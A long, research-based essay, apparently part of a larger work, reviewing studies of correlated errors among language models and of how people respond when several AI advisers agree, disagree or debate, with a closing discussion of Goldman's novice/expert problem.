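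This claim covers many cases, but Dellsén excludes questions on which experts are now almost infallible, such as whether the Earth is round. The argument also assumes that the layperson has only the experts' opinions to go on, which Dellsén concedes is rarely true. Dellsén answers the objection that some of the assumptions are unrealistic by saying that such simplifications are common in science and help to show which factors matter.

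AI models that answer separately don't copy a majority, but shared training data could have a similar effect. Dissent among them would be reassuring, though, only if their shared errors made them nearly unanimous. That would need to be checked on real models.

### How correlated models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models, most now long out of date. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models might therefore give users second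 opinions that are less independent.

Newer models still share errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote often did not select it.

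In the study by Manrique and colleagues, majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points higher than the average model, so a user who didn't know which model to choose would have gained from it. They conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best.

Unanimous answers were also right at least 95% of the time, since all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only five. In both this test and Kohli's, when some models shared an error, at least one other model usually gave a different answer, so there is little sign of the reversal that Gunn and colleagues describe. It could still occur on questions where nearly everyone holds the same misconception.

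Asking one model many times is a weaker check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which members of a graduate computing course put each question to an OpenAI model 50 times. Agreement among a model's answers only weakly predicted whether its most common answer was right, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Of those consistent answers, 48% were wrong, compared with 52% of its answers overall, so consistency was almost no evidence that they were right.

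GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, and other models can do better. In a smaller check on 48 of the questions, 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's consistent answers were wrong. Ding also found that models from different companies shared errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as many as chance would predict. Ding warns that a few questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make models look wrong together when they were right.

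A similar doubt affects *Agreement Is Not Validity*, in which Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The models read 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions and classified why the student had gone wrong. Cohn and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the answers that two human raters had agreed on. The two raters had scored just 0.59 with each other before discussing their differences, so the human answers are an uncertain standard. Even so, a user who saw the three models agree would have thought the diagnosis more settled than it was.

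An obvious remedy is to consult models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than people expect. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, they would both accept the same 1% of false claims. With an error correlation of 0.36, that overlap rises to 4.2%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 3.3%, while halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%.

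Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations, one within model families and one across them, using one method of reading judgements from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. With that method, 9.8% of false claims were accepted by both models in a same-family pair, and 8.9% by both models in a mixed-family pair. With another method the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families didn't help. A second model's accuracy may matter more than who made it.

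### Repeated reports from one source

People need to account for shared sources to use agreement well, but experiments suggest that they often don't. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), 240 people read invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same five articles, but with the optimistic ones all citing the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

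Citing four experts raised confidence by 15 points compared with the third group, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants had noticed the repetition, since they identified the experts they had read about at a rate well above chance.

Some of this may be reasonable, since an economist whom four journalists all consult may be unusually good. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the journalists with students who had no expertise, and got nearly the same result. In another experiment, they first asked people which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose separate sources, but even these people did not rate claims from separate sources significantly higher. The gap in their ratings was 6 points, though, and the group was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

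The effect largely disappeared when the articles were about a bear on a school campus. Confidence rose by 23 points when the articles cited several witnesses, but by only 4 when they cited the same one. People seem to understand dependence between sources when it is obvious that only one person saw the event.

*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the finding further. Participants read up to ten mock social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. After four posts, their confidence was similar whether the posts cited different experts or the same one. With more posts, it kept rising if the experts were new but levelled off if the same expert was repeated. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, found the same pattern. The four articles in the original experiments may therefore have been too few for the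 difference to show.

Connor Desai and colleagues also review other studies, whose results are mixed. In a 2022 study, people gave more weight to independent sources only when the researchers strongly emphasised the independence. In a 2025 study, the group as a whole slightly preferred independent sources, but only 23% of participants did so consistently. FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to replicate *The Illusion of Consensus*. The attempt was a student project published in 2023, and the database classes it as failed.

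None of these experiments involved AI advisers. Participants could also see which expert each article cited, whereas someone who consults two chatbots usually can't see what training data the two share.

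## How people respond when AI advisers agree

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people find it hard to contradict a unanimous group. Solomon Asch asked people an easy question about the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. On average they went along with the group in 37% of trials. Several teams have now tested whether groups of AI systems have a similar effect.

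People might follow a unanimous group for at least three reasons. They may give in to social pressure to fit in, which psychologists call normative conformity. They may think the group is likely to be right because they assume several advisers are unlikely to make the same mistake, which is called informational conformity. Or they may save effort by treating agreement as a reason to stop checking. The reason matters in practice because telling users that their advisers share training data might correct a false sense of confirmation, but would do less about pressure to fit in.

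### Panels of one, three and five AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a two-step experiment with 260 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and a follow-up with 88 more. Each participant made 50 yes-or-no predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They received advice from one, three or five AIs. The AIs were decision trees, simple statistical models, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Each AI was right in 35 of the 50 cases (70%), and participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

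In two of the three tasks, people did better with advice from three AIs than from one. Average accuracy in the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy in the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs had no significant effect on predictions of reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task, but each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. In the dating task, people with three AIs typically scored less than the 70% they would have got by following any single AI throughout.

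Agreement within the panel affected reliance much more than the panel's size did. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from that of the majority of a three-AI panel.

| Task | Panel's vote | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3–0 | 90% | 79% |
| Income | 2–1 | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 3–0 | 54% | 58% |
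| Reoffending | 2–1 | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 3–0 | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | 2–1 | 37% | 35% |

When the panel was unanimous, people switched far more often in every task, whether the panel was right or wrong. A single dissenter therefore reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The figures for wrong unanimous panels are rough, because unanimous panels were usually right and many participants must have seen only a few such cases.

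Participants had some reason to follow unanimous panels more often. Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the AIs agreed, and unanimous panels in their experiment were right more often than split ones. Participants may still have given agreement too much weight.

Panels of five show what happens as disagreement grows. These are the shares of cases in which people gave up their first answer to join the majority:

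| Task | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

When one AI in a panel of five dissented, people were significantly less likely to switch their answers in the reoffending and dating tasks. This did not clearly improve their judgement, though Tsuchiya and Baba welcome it as a way to weaken the pressure to conform. The dissenter did not make people significantly more likely to keep a right answer against a wrong majority in any of the three tasks. In the reoffending task, people joined a right majority in 68% of cases when the panel was unanimous but only 35% when one AI dissented. Their accuracy in cases where they had first disagreed with the panel fell from 67% to 37%.

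When the AIs split 3–2, seeing their advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task. People switched to a single AI's answer in 54% of cases for income, 33% for reoffending and 43% for dating, but they joined a 3–2 majority less often. If the AIs' errors were independent, a 3–2 vote would be as informative as one AI's answer, because two of the majority votes would cancel out the two dissenting ones. But cases that split the panel are probably harder, so some extra caution may have been justified.

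Confidence followed the same pattern. It rose after unanimous advice in every task. It fell after a 2–1 split, and after a 3–2 split in the income and reoffending tasks.

### Photographs and specifications

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of agreement from its value as evidence. They had 240 people judge whether used cars on a German website were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both together. Every participant saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones. Three car experts had decided the correct answers.

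The researchers chose the cars so that the overall assessment was right 75% of the time both when the separate assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was not evidence that the advice was right or wrong.

| | Separate assessments hidden | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed: people followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
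| They agreed: people overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| They disagreed: people followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| They disagreed: people overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the assessments agree made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing them disagree changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues had instead predicted that the separate assessments would help most when they revealed a conflict.

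Showing the agreement still raised the share of correct decisions by 3.8 percentage points, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, showing agreement would lower this share when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Across the conditions, people made correct decisions between 61.8% and 66.9% of the time, but they would have reached 75% by following every recommendation.

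Half of the participants in each group also saw written explanations. The explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three points, mainly because people followed correct advice more often. The explanations did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice.

Participants never learned whether their decisions were correct, so they could not discover that agreement was uninformative. It was reasonable for them to assume that it was informative, since agreement among AI systems is often some evidence that their advice is correct. The experiment shows that people rely on agreement even when it is uninformative, but it does not show that they would keep doing so after seeing the results of their decisions.

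The finding about disagreement is harder to interpret. Mishra and colleagues did not record whether participants looked at the separate assessments, so some may have missed the conflict. Others may have seen it without knowing what it meant, because the interface had no instruction to treat it as a warning. The assessments based on photographs also tended to rate prices as reasonable, which may have made their disagreement with the specifications seem unimportant. Disagreement may predict errors in real systems, but this experiment can't show whether people would learn to use it.

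The advice was wrong for only eight cars with agreeing assessments and eight with disagreeing ones, so the particular cars could have affected how often people caught errors. The experiment also recorded no answers before people saw the advice, so some who "followed" it would have given the same answer anyway. The difference between the two displays is still informative because assignment was random.

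Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. That would avoid the false reassurance, but it would also have removed the 3.8-point gain in this experiment. Showing the conflict did not help people catch errors in the experiment either. Users who knew the rule could also infer that the assessments agreed whenever the system showed only one.

### Groups that argue with the user

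The advisers in those two experiments only gave their answers. Agreement can have a less predictable effect when several agents hold a discussion with the user.

In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people in Britain and the United States hold two discussions with three agents built on GPT-4o, a model that is now outdated. One discussion was about a question of value, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip, and the other was about a factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 before the discussion and after each of four rounds.

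For 41 participants, all three agents opposed their starting opinion throughout. For another 43, one agent opposed it and two supported it. The remaining 43 also began with one opposing agent, but one of the two supporting agents joined it in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On factual claims, opinions moved most when all three agents opposed the participant. The coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model imply that opinions moved by an average of about 31 points with three opponents, 24 with one, and 18 when supporters changed sides. After the first round, opinions in the unanimous group had already moved significantly more than those in the group with changing supporters. On questions of value, opinions moved by about 11 points in all three groups.

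These figures count movement in either direction. In the same model, the estimated net movement towards the opposing side on factual claims was about 12 points with three opponents and 13 with one. Lee and Lee found no reliable differences between the groups on this measure. Unanimous opposition seems to have moved people's opinions more, but not clearly further towards the agents' view, because some people moved towards the agents while others became surer of their original view.

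The comparison has two other weaknesses. Three opponents make more arguments than one, so opinions may have moved further because of the extra arguments as well as the agreement. The agents also opposed whatever the participant first thought, so they argued for a true claim with some people and a false one with others. The experiment measured how far opinions moved, not whether they became more accurate.

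In a second paper on the same experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) analysed participants' written comments. When the agents sounded repetitive, scripted or unresponsive, people often concluded that the agents were coordinating to pressure them, and held on to their own view more firmly. Some participants also distrusted agents that agreed with them, dismissing the two supporters as "yes-men" and considering the lone opponent more independent. When supporters changed sides, some participants became more confident in the emerging view, while others suspected that the change was staged.

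Lee and Lee also sorted participants by how their opinions changed over the whole discussion. On factual claims, 10 of the 41 people facing three opponents moved steadily towards their opponents' view, compared with 14 of the 43 facing one. Seven people facing three opponents and six facing one became firmer in their original view, and most of the rest went back and forth.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), avoided the problem of unequal arguments. In it, 93 people discussed driverless cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. A single agent presented all the scripted arguments, or several agents divided the same arguments among themselves, so only the number of agents changed. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. The system used GPT-4, which is long outdated,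 but only for short replies, so a newer model might not change the results much.

When the agents disagreed with participants, a group of three moved opinions towards its own side by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.16 points the other way. The effect of five agents did not differ significantly from that of one. Song and colleagues suggest that participants resisted five opposing agents because they felt their freedom to decide was threatened, a reaction psychologists call reactance.

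That explanation is uncertain, since each group had only about 30 people and a non-significant result doesn't show that five agents had no effect. It also fits poorly with participants' own accounts. The share who said opposing agents had changed their opinion at least somewhat rose from 18% with one agent to 29% with three and 37% with five. In *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), people who discussed two paintings with five agents shifted their opinions significantly more than people who discussed them with one, so five agents don't always provoke resistance.

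When the agents took the participant's side, opinions became more extreme with five agents than with three, moving 0.58 points further from the midpoint of the scale compared with 0.13. With one agent, they moved 0.25 points, which did not differ significantly from either result, so the effect did not increase steadily with the number of agents.

### When agreement persuades and when it arouses suspicion

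In these experiments, agreement increased reliance most clearly when the question had a right answer and the advisers simply gave their assessments, as with the prediction tasks and the used cars. Agreement doesn't make an opinion correct on questions of value, and in Lee and Lee's experiment, agreement among the agents made no measurable difference on such questions. Song and colleagues found an effect on social issues, but only on one of their two topics.

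People became suspicious mainly when agents kept arguing with them. When agents repeat one another over several rounds, people have more chances to notice that the agents are following a script, and those who notice have a reason to discount the agreement. Their suspicion could be accurate, because the researchers in both discussion experiments had told the agents which side to take. But suspicion can also lead people to reject true claims.

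How the interface presents agreement may also matter. In Song and colleagues' experiment, a host agent pointed out that the other agents agreed. Two participants said this made them feel like outsiders, and another compared the group to "a high school clique". The prediction and used-car experiments had no host to single people out.

The experiments compared here differ in many ways, including their tasks, participants and measures. No single experiment varied both the type of question and whether the advisers argued or only answered. The results are also much more about reliance and changes of opinion than about trust.

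### Pressure, confirmation or saved effort

The evidence for social pressure comes mostly from discussions. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, participants who faced five agents reported feeling more obliged to agree than those who faced one, but their ratings of how much they relied on the agents' information did not differ significantly. The share who found opposing arguments convincing was also similar with one agent (32%), three (27%) and five (36%). Song and colleagues suggest that people saw the agents as one system repeating itself, which would increase the pressure to agree without adding credibility.

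Pressure explains the results of the prediction tasks less well. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether the AI had seemed pushy or put them under pressure. Average answers were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and were no higher overall with five AIs than with one. The 88 people in their follow-up received advice from three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style. If people were trying to fit in with a group, a more human group should have influenced them more, but accuracy and reliance did not change significantly. Pressure explains the used-car results even less well, because people are unlikely to try to fit in with two assessments within one system.

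Perceived confirmation fits those results better. One participant in the reoffending task wrote that when the AIs kept presenting a different view, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Tsuchiya and Baba argue that people treat agreement among AIs as a sign of accuracy when a question has a right answer, which could explain why Song and colleagues saw no such effect on social issues. The difference Lee and Lee found between factual claims and questions of value is consistent with this argument.

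However, the statistical evidence is weaker than the comments suggest. Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AI was more intelligent than they were, switched their answers more often. Across all tasks and panel sizes, three of the 18 correlations were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. They also argue that simple vote-counting can't explain why five AIs were no better than three. But if the AIs made many of the same errors, a fourth and fifth vote would add little even for someone who only counted votes.

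Saved effort could produce much the same results as perceived confirmation. People will follow more right advice and more wrong advice, as participants did, whether they stop examining a car once the two assessments agree or examine every car carefully but give agreement too much weight. Mishra and colleagues also consider a herding effect, in which people follow the majority despite their own doubts, but say their data can't establish it.

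To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary conditions that these experiments held constant. If people are looking for confirmation, telling them that the assessments come from the same model should weaken the effect of agreement, and evidence that they are independent should strengthen it. If people are saving effort, they should spend less time on a case once they see agreement, and requiring them to examine the case first should reduce the effect. Tsuchiya and Baba propose tracking eye movements and measuring response times, and Mishra and colleagues propose varying how independent the sources are and whether agreement predicts correctness.

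## How people respond when advice conflicts

When a single AI in a panel disagreed with the others, people were less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied a simpler conflict, between one AI's recommendation and one second opinion.

### Second opinions on every case

In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, 428 people labelled 20 film reviews as positive or negative. Everyone saw the label chosen by an AI that was right on 15 of the 20. Three of the four groups also saw a label from another crowd worker, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers selected these workers so that they agreed with the AI about 77% of the time in one group, 50% in another and 30% in the third.

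Second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance in all three groups. Even when the workers usually agreed with the AI, the share of wrong advice that people followed fell by 12 percentage points, and the share of right advice they rejected rose by 6. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so this works out to a loss of about 1.6 points in accuracy. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between groups. If people reacted the same way to a weaker AI, second opinions would have improved accuracy when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time.

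A dissenting opinion should count for more when it comes from someone who is usually right. Lu and colleagues report how often the workers agreed with the AI's right and wrong answers. Because there were only two possible labels, those rates also show how accurate the workers were. The last two columns of the table are calculated from a statistical model in the paper and apply to a typical participant and review.

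| Second opinion | Workers' accuracy | Chance that the AI was right | People followed right advice | People followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | – | 75% | 87% | 79% |
| Disagreement from high-agreement workers | 72% | 57% | 67% | 55% |
| Disagreement from medium-agreement workers | 52% | 73% | 72% | 59% |
| Disagreement from low-agreement workers | 42% | 74% | 73% | 49% |

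The low-agreement workers were less accurate than a coin toss. Their disagreement was almost no evidence against the AI, but it discouraged people from following correct advice nearly as much as disagreement from the best workers did. Participants saw only a label, not how accurate the worker was. Lu and colleagues suspect that people used the amount of disagreement as a rough guide to the AI's quality, without working out who was right about each review.

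In a second experiment, with 516 people, some participants were told that the same second opinions came from another AI. The stated source made no significant difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, over-reliance fell in three, and accuracy fell significantly in two. The "AI" opinions were really the crowd workers' labels, though, so the experiment tested only the effect of what people believed about the source, not how they respond to a real second AI.

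The AI in these experiments was built on RoBERTa, a long-outdated language model from 2019. Participants also spent only five to eight seconds on each review of nearly 300 words, too little time to read most of the text. The results therefore probably describe quick labelling work better than careful decisions.

### Second opinions on request

In their third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues showed a second opinion only when a participant clicked a button. Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose, but the fall in over-reliance was no longer significant.

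The results looked better among people who requested a second opinion at least once. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with a similar person who had never had that option. When the second opinions came from high-agreement workers, people who requested them followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. When the opinions came from low-agreement workers, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose.

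Only 31 people asked for an opinion from the high-agreement workers, about a third of those who could. That is too few to rule out the six-point rise in under-reliance from the first experiment. The people who chose to ask may also have already been more doubtful or more careful than those who didn't. Matching people on age, education and similar traits can't fully correct for that.

Lu and colleagues suggest that asking for an opinion helps because people ask more often when the AI is wrong. But the difference was small. Those 31 people asked about 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

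### Why conflict inside one system changed nothing

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people did not change their decisions when they saw that an AI's assessment of a car's photos conflicted with its assessment of the specifications. This may be partly because the screen also showed an overall verdict based on both. Participants could reasonably assume that the system had already resolved the conflict, whereas people in the film-review experiments had to resolve it themselves.

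The experiments also differed in how many labels supported the advice. A car could only be reasonably priced or overpriced, so when the two assessments conflicted, one always matched the overall verdict. Participants therefore saw two labels supporting the advice and one opposing it, whereas those in the film-review experiments saw one of each.

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) came close to testing whether a separate adviser matters. In the study, 178 people judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from simple text classifiers that are now outdated. One group saw the main model's verdict, with the words that supported it highlighted. Another group also saw a second model's opposite verdict and its supporting words. A third group saw only the main model's verdict, but with the words for and against it highlighted.

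People followed wrong advice significantly less often when a second model disagreed than when the main model showed evidence on both sides. Contrary evidence may be more persuasive when it comes from a separate adviser, but the second model also gave an opposing verdict, which alone could explain the difference.

Reingold and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy, and they argue that accuracy would have dropped if people had merely become more sceptical. This interpretation is too generous, because people who follow less wrong advice without becoming more accurate are probably rejecting more right advice too. A later group of 45 people who had no AI were 61% accurate, about the same as the other groups, and gave much the same answers as people who saw the two models disagree. The conflicting advice seems to have cancelled out and left the people who saw it with their own judgement.

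Reingold and colleagues used only reviews on which the two models disagreed. Because disagreement appeared every time, participants could not use it to tell which of the main model's answers were wrong, and they had little other information to judge by.

Explaining each side of a disagreement therefore had much the same effect here as showing the disagreement did in the film-review experiments. Mishra and colleagues also gave a quarter of their participants a written case for each assessment. They suggest explaining the conflict itself and telling users what it means for the system's reliability, which none of these experiments tested. One study they cite gives some reason to think the content of an explanation matters, because contradictions within a single explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers.

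### Two AIs argue before a human judge

In a debate, each side can also answer the other's points. AI safety researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that a capable opponent will expose a false claim. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

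For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. All the advisers ran on GPT-4o, which is now outdated, and had relevant sources to cite. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views, and the difference among sceptics was not significant.

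Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with a single adviser. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would have scored 0.25, which is better than people did with a single adviser.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, though, because the adviser is wrong half the time, and few people would keep using an assistant like that. The published figures imply that people were right 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If people responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, consultancy would match debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when there is a serious risk that a single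 adviser is wrong or dishonest.

An opponent can also point out what an adviser leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier consultancy experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total, on science and technology topics that few of them knew well. The debaters and the single adviser were all Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser.

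The 16-point rise is statistically significant, but accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the participants to hold a false belief about the topic. The percentages imply that about 92 people read a debate, and in a group that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or than the single adviser's 48.8%. The result is stronger evidence that debate can weaken mistaken beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

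When Carro and colleagues pooled their debate and group-discussion experiments, judges were right 61% of the time after reading a debate, but those at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. Combining judges' answers helped. The majority vote of small groups was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, although letting judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

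Carro and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on debate as mixed. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. When debaters had no such advantage, judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly. One recent study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate seems to need debaters who know something the judge doesn't and can show the judge enough of it to affect the decision.

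### When the AI contradicts the user

Advice can also conflict with what the user already thinks. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice and risk and found that researchers rarely created such conflicts on purpose, and often measured trust without measuring what people did afterwards.

In the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues recorded people's first answers. When the single adviser contradicted them, people switched 75% of the time if the adviser was right and 51% if it was wrong, so they could tell right advice from wrong to some extent. But their first answers were more often right than wrong, so the adviser contradicted 140 right answers and only 83 wrong ones. Accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

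Those with mainstream views abandoned 60% of the right answers that the adviser contradicted, and sceptics abandoned 39%. People seem to have given in too easily, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggers resistance.

On personal questions, people may agree with an adviser's decision but not the adviser's reasons, or the other way round. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two by giving 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation. Park and colleagues treated going to the party as the choice that matched the values of someone who ranked caring for others above achievement.

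That person would have seen advice from three AI advisers:

- One recommended the party because being there shows care, so it shared both the decision and the reasons.
- One recommended the party because going would strengthen the person's reputation, so it shared only the decision.
- One recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself, so it shared only the reasons.

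When choosing an adviser for a similar problem, participants picked the one that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value a different perspective if it starts from their own values. This would be an exception to the tendency to trust chatbots that agree with them.

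But two of the three advisers recommended the option that the person's values favoured, and together they received 60% of the choices. The adviser that shared only the person's reasons may have come first because it was the only one recommending the other option, while choices for the favoured option were divided between two advisers. Sharing the person's reasons also made no measurable difference between those two. No adviser recommended the other option on the basis of the other value, so it is unclear whether people liked the opposing adviser's reasons or just its recommendation.

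Park and colleagues also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do, so some who chose the "opposing" adviser may have already agreed with it.

The preference weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as responding to a conflict with someone close or screening job candidates. The gap between the adviser that shared only participants' reasons and the one that shared both shifted by 12.9 percentage points in favour of the latter. Participants were also warier when the AI had a larger role, refusing all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of those about drafting a message and 38% of those about letting an AI act for them. The questions had no right answer, and Park and colleagues did not measure whether the advice changed any decisions.

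### How a non-expert can choose

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The layperson doesn't know enough to settle the question directly and has no time to become an expert. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might help, and an interface could supply some of each.

| Goldman's evidence | What an interface could show | Main difficulty |
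|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Each system's case and its reply to the other | The user may be unable to check the claims |
| Agreement from other experts | How many other systems give each answer | The systems may share errors |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Independent test results and audits | These describe a system, not a single answer |
| Interests and biases | Who runs the system, and whether it was told to take a side | The company may not want to reveal this |
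| Track records | How often each system was right on similar questions | Someone must find out the right answers |

Goldman distinguished two ways arguments can help. A layperson who can check an expert's premises and reasoning has direct grounds for believing the conclusion. Laypeople can rarely do this, because only experts can assess many of the premises. But a layperson may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. This gives indirect grounds for thinking the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

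Goldman warned against relying on quick, smooth answers, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more about the subject. Smoothness is an even worse guide with language models, which can argue either side of a question fluently. A judge also can't infer greater expertise from better arguing when both debaters are copies of one model, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, because neither copy has more expertise. If one argues better, its side may be easier to defend, but that helps the judge only if true claims tend to be easier to defend than false ones.

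Numbers can mislead as well. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds nothing.

The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that Goldman and later writers were right to give up on having novices settle questions on which experts disagree, but that judging the experts' reliability won't dependably lead novices to better-justified beliefs either.

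Track records seem the most promising of the five for AI, because software can answer thousands of test questions and record the results. When two systems disagree, the most useful record is how often each was right on past questions where they also disagreed. In the first film-review experiment, participants would have seen that the AI was right in 57% of its disagreements with the high-agreement workers and 74% of those with the low-agreement workers. Such a record requires enough past disagreements of the same kind and a way to find out who was right. Finding out is easy for film reviews with known ratings, but could take years for legal advice and may never be possible for a dilemma about a friend's birthday.

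## Explanations and sources

When no track record is available, an AI system can still give reasons for its answer or link to documents that support it. Such explanations often make people more likely to follow the advice, whether it is right or wrong, although designers have long hoped they would help people judge when to follow it.

### What an explanation would have to do

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities an explanation can have. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them do something, such as make a more accurate decision. People can find an explanation coherent even when it misdescribes the model, and a faithful explanation can fail to help the person reading it.

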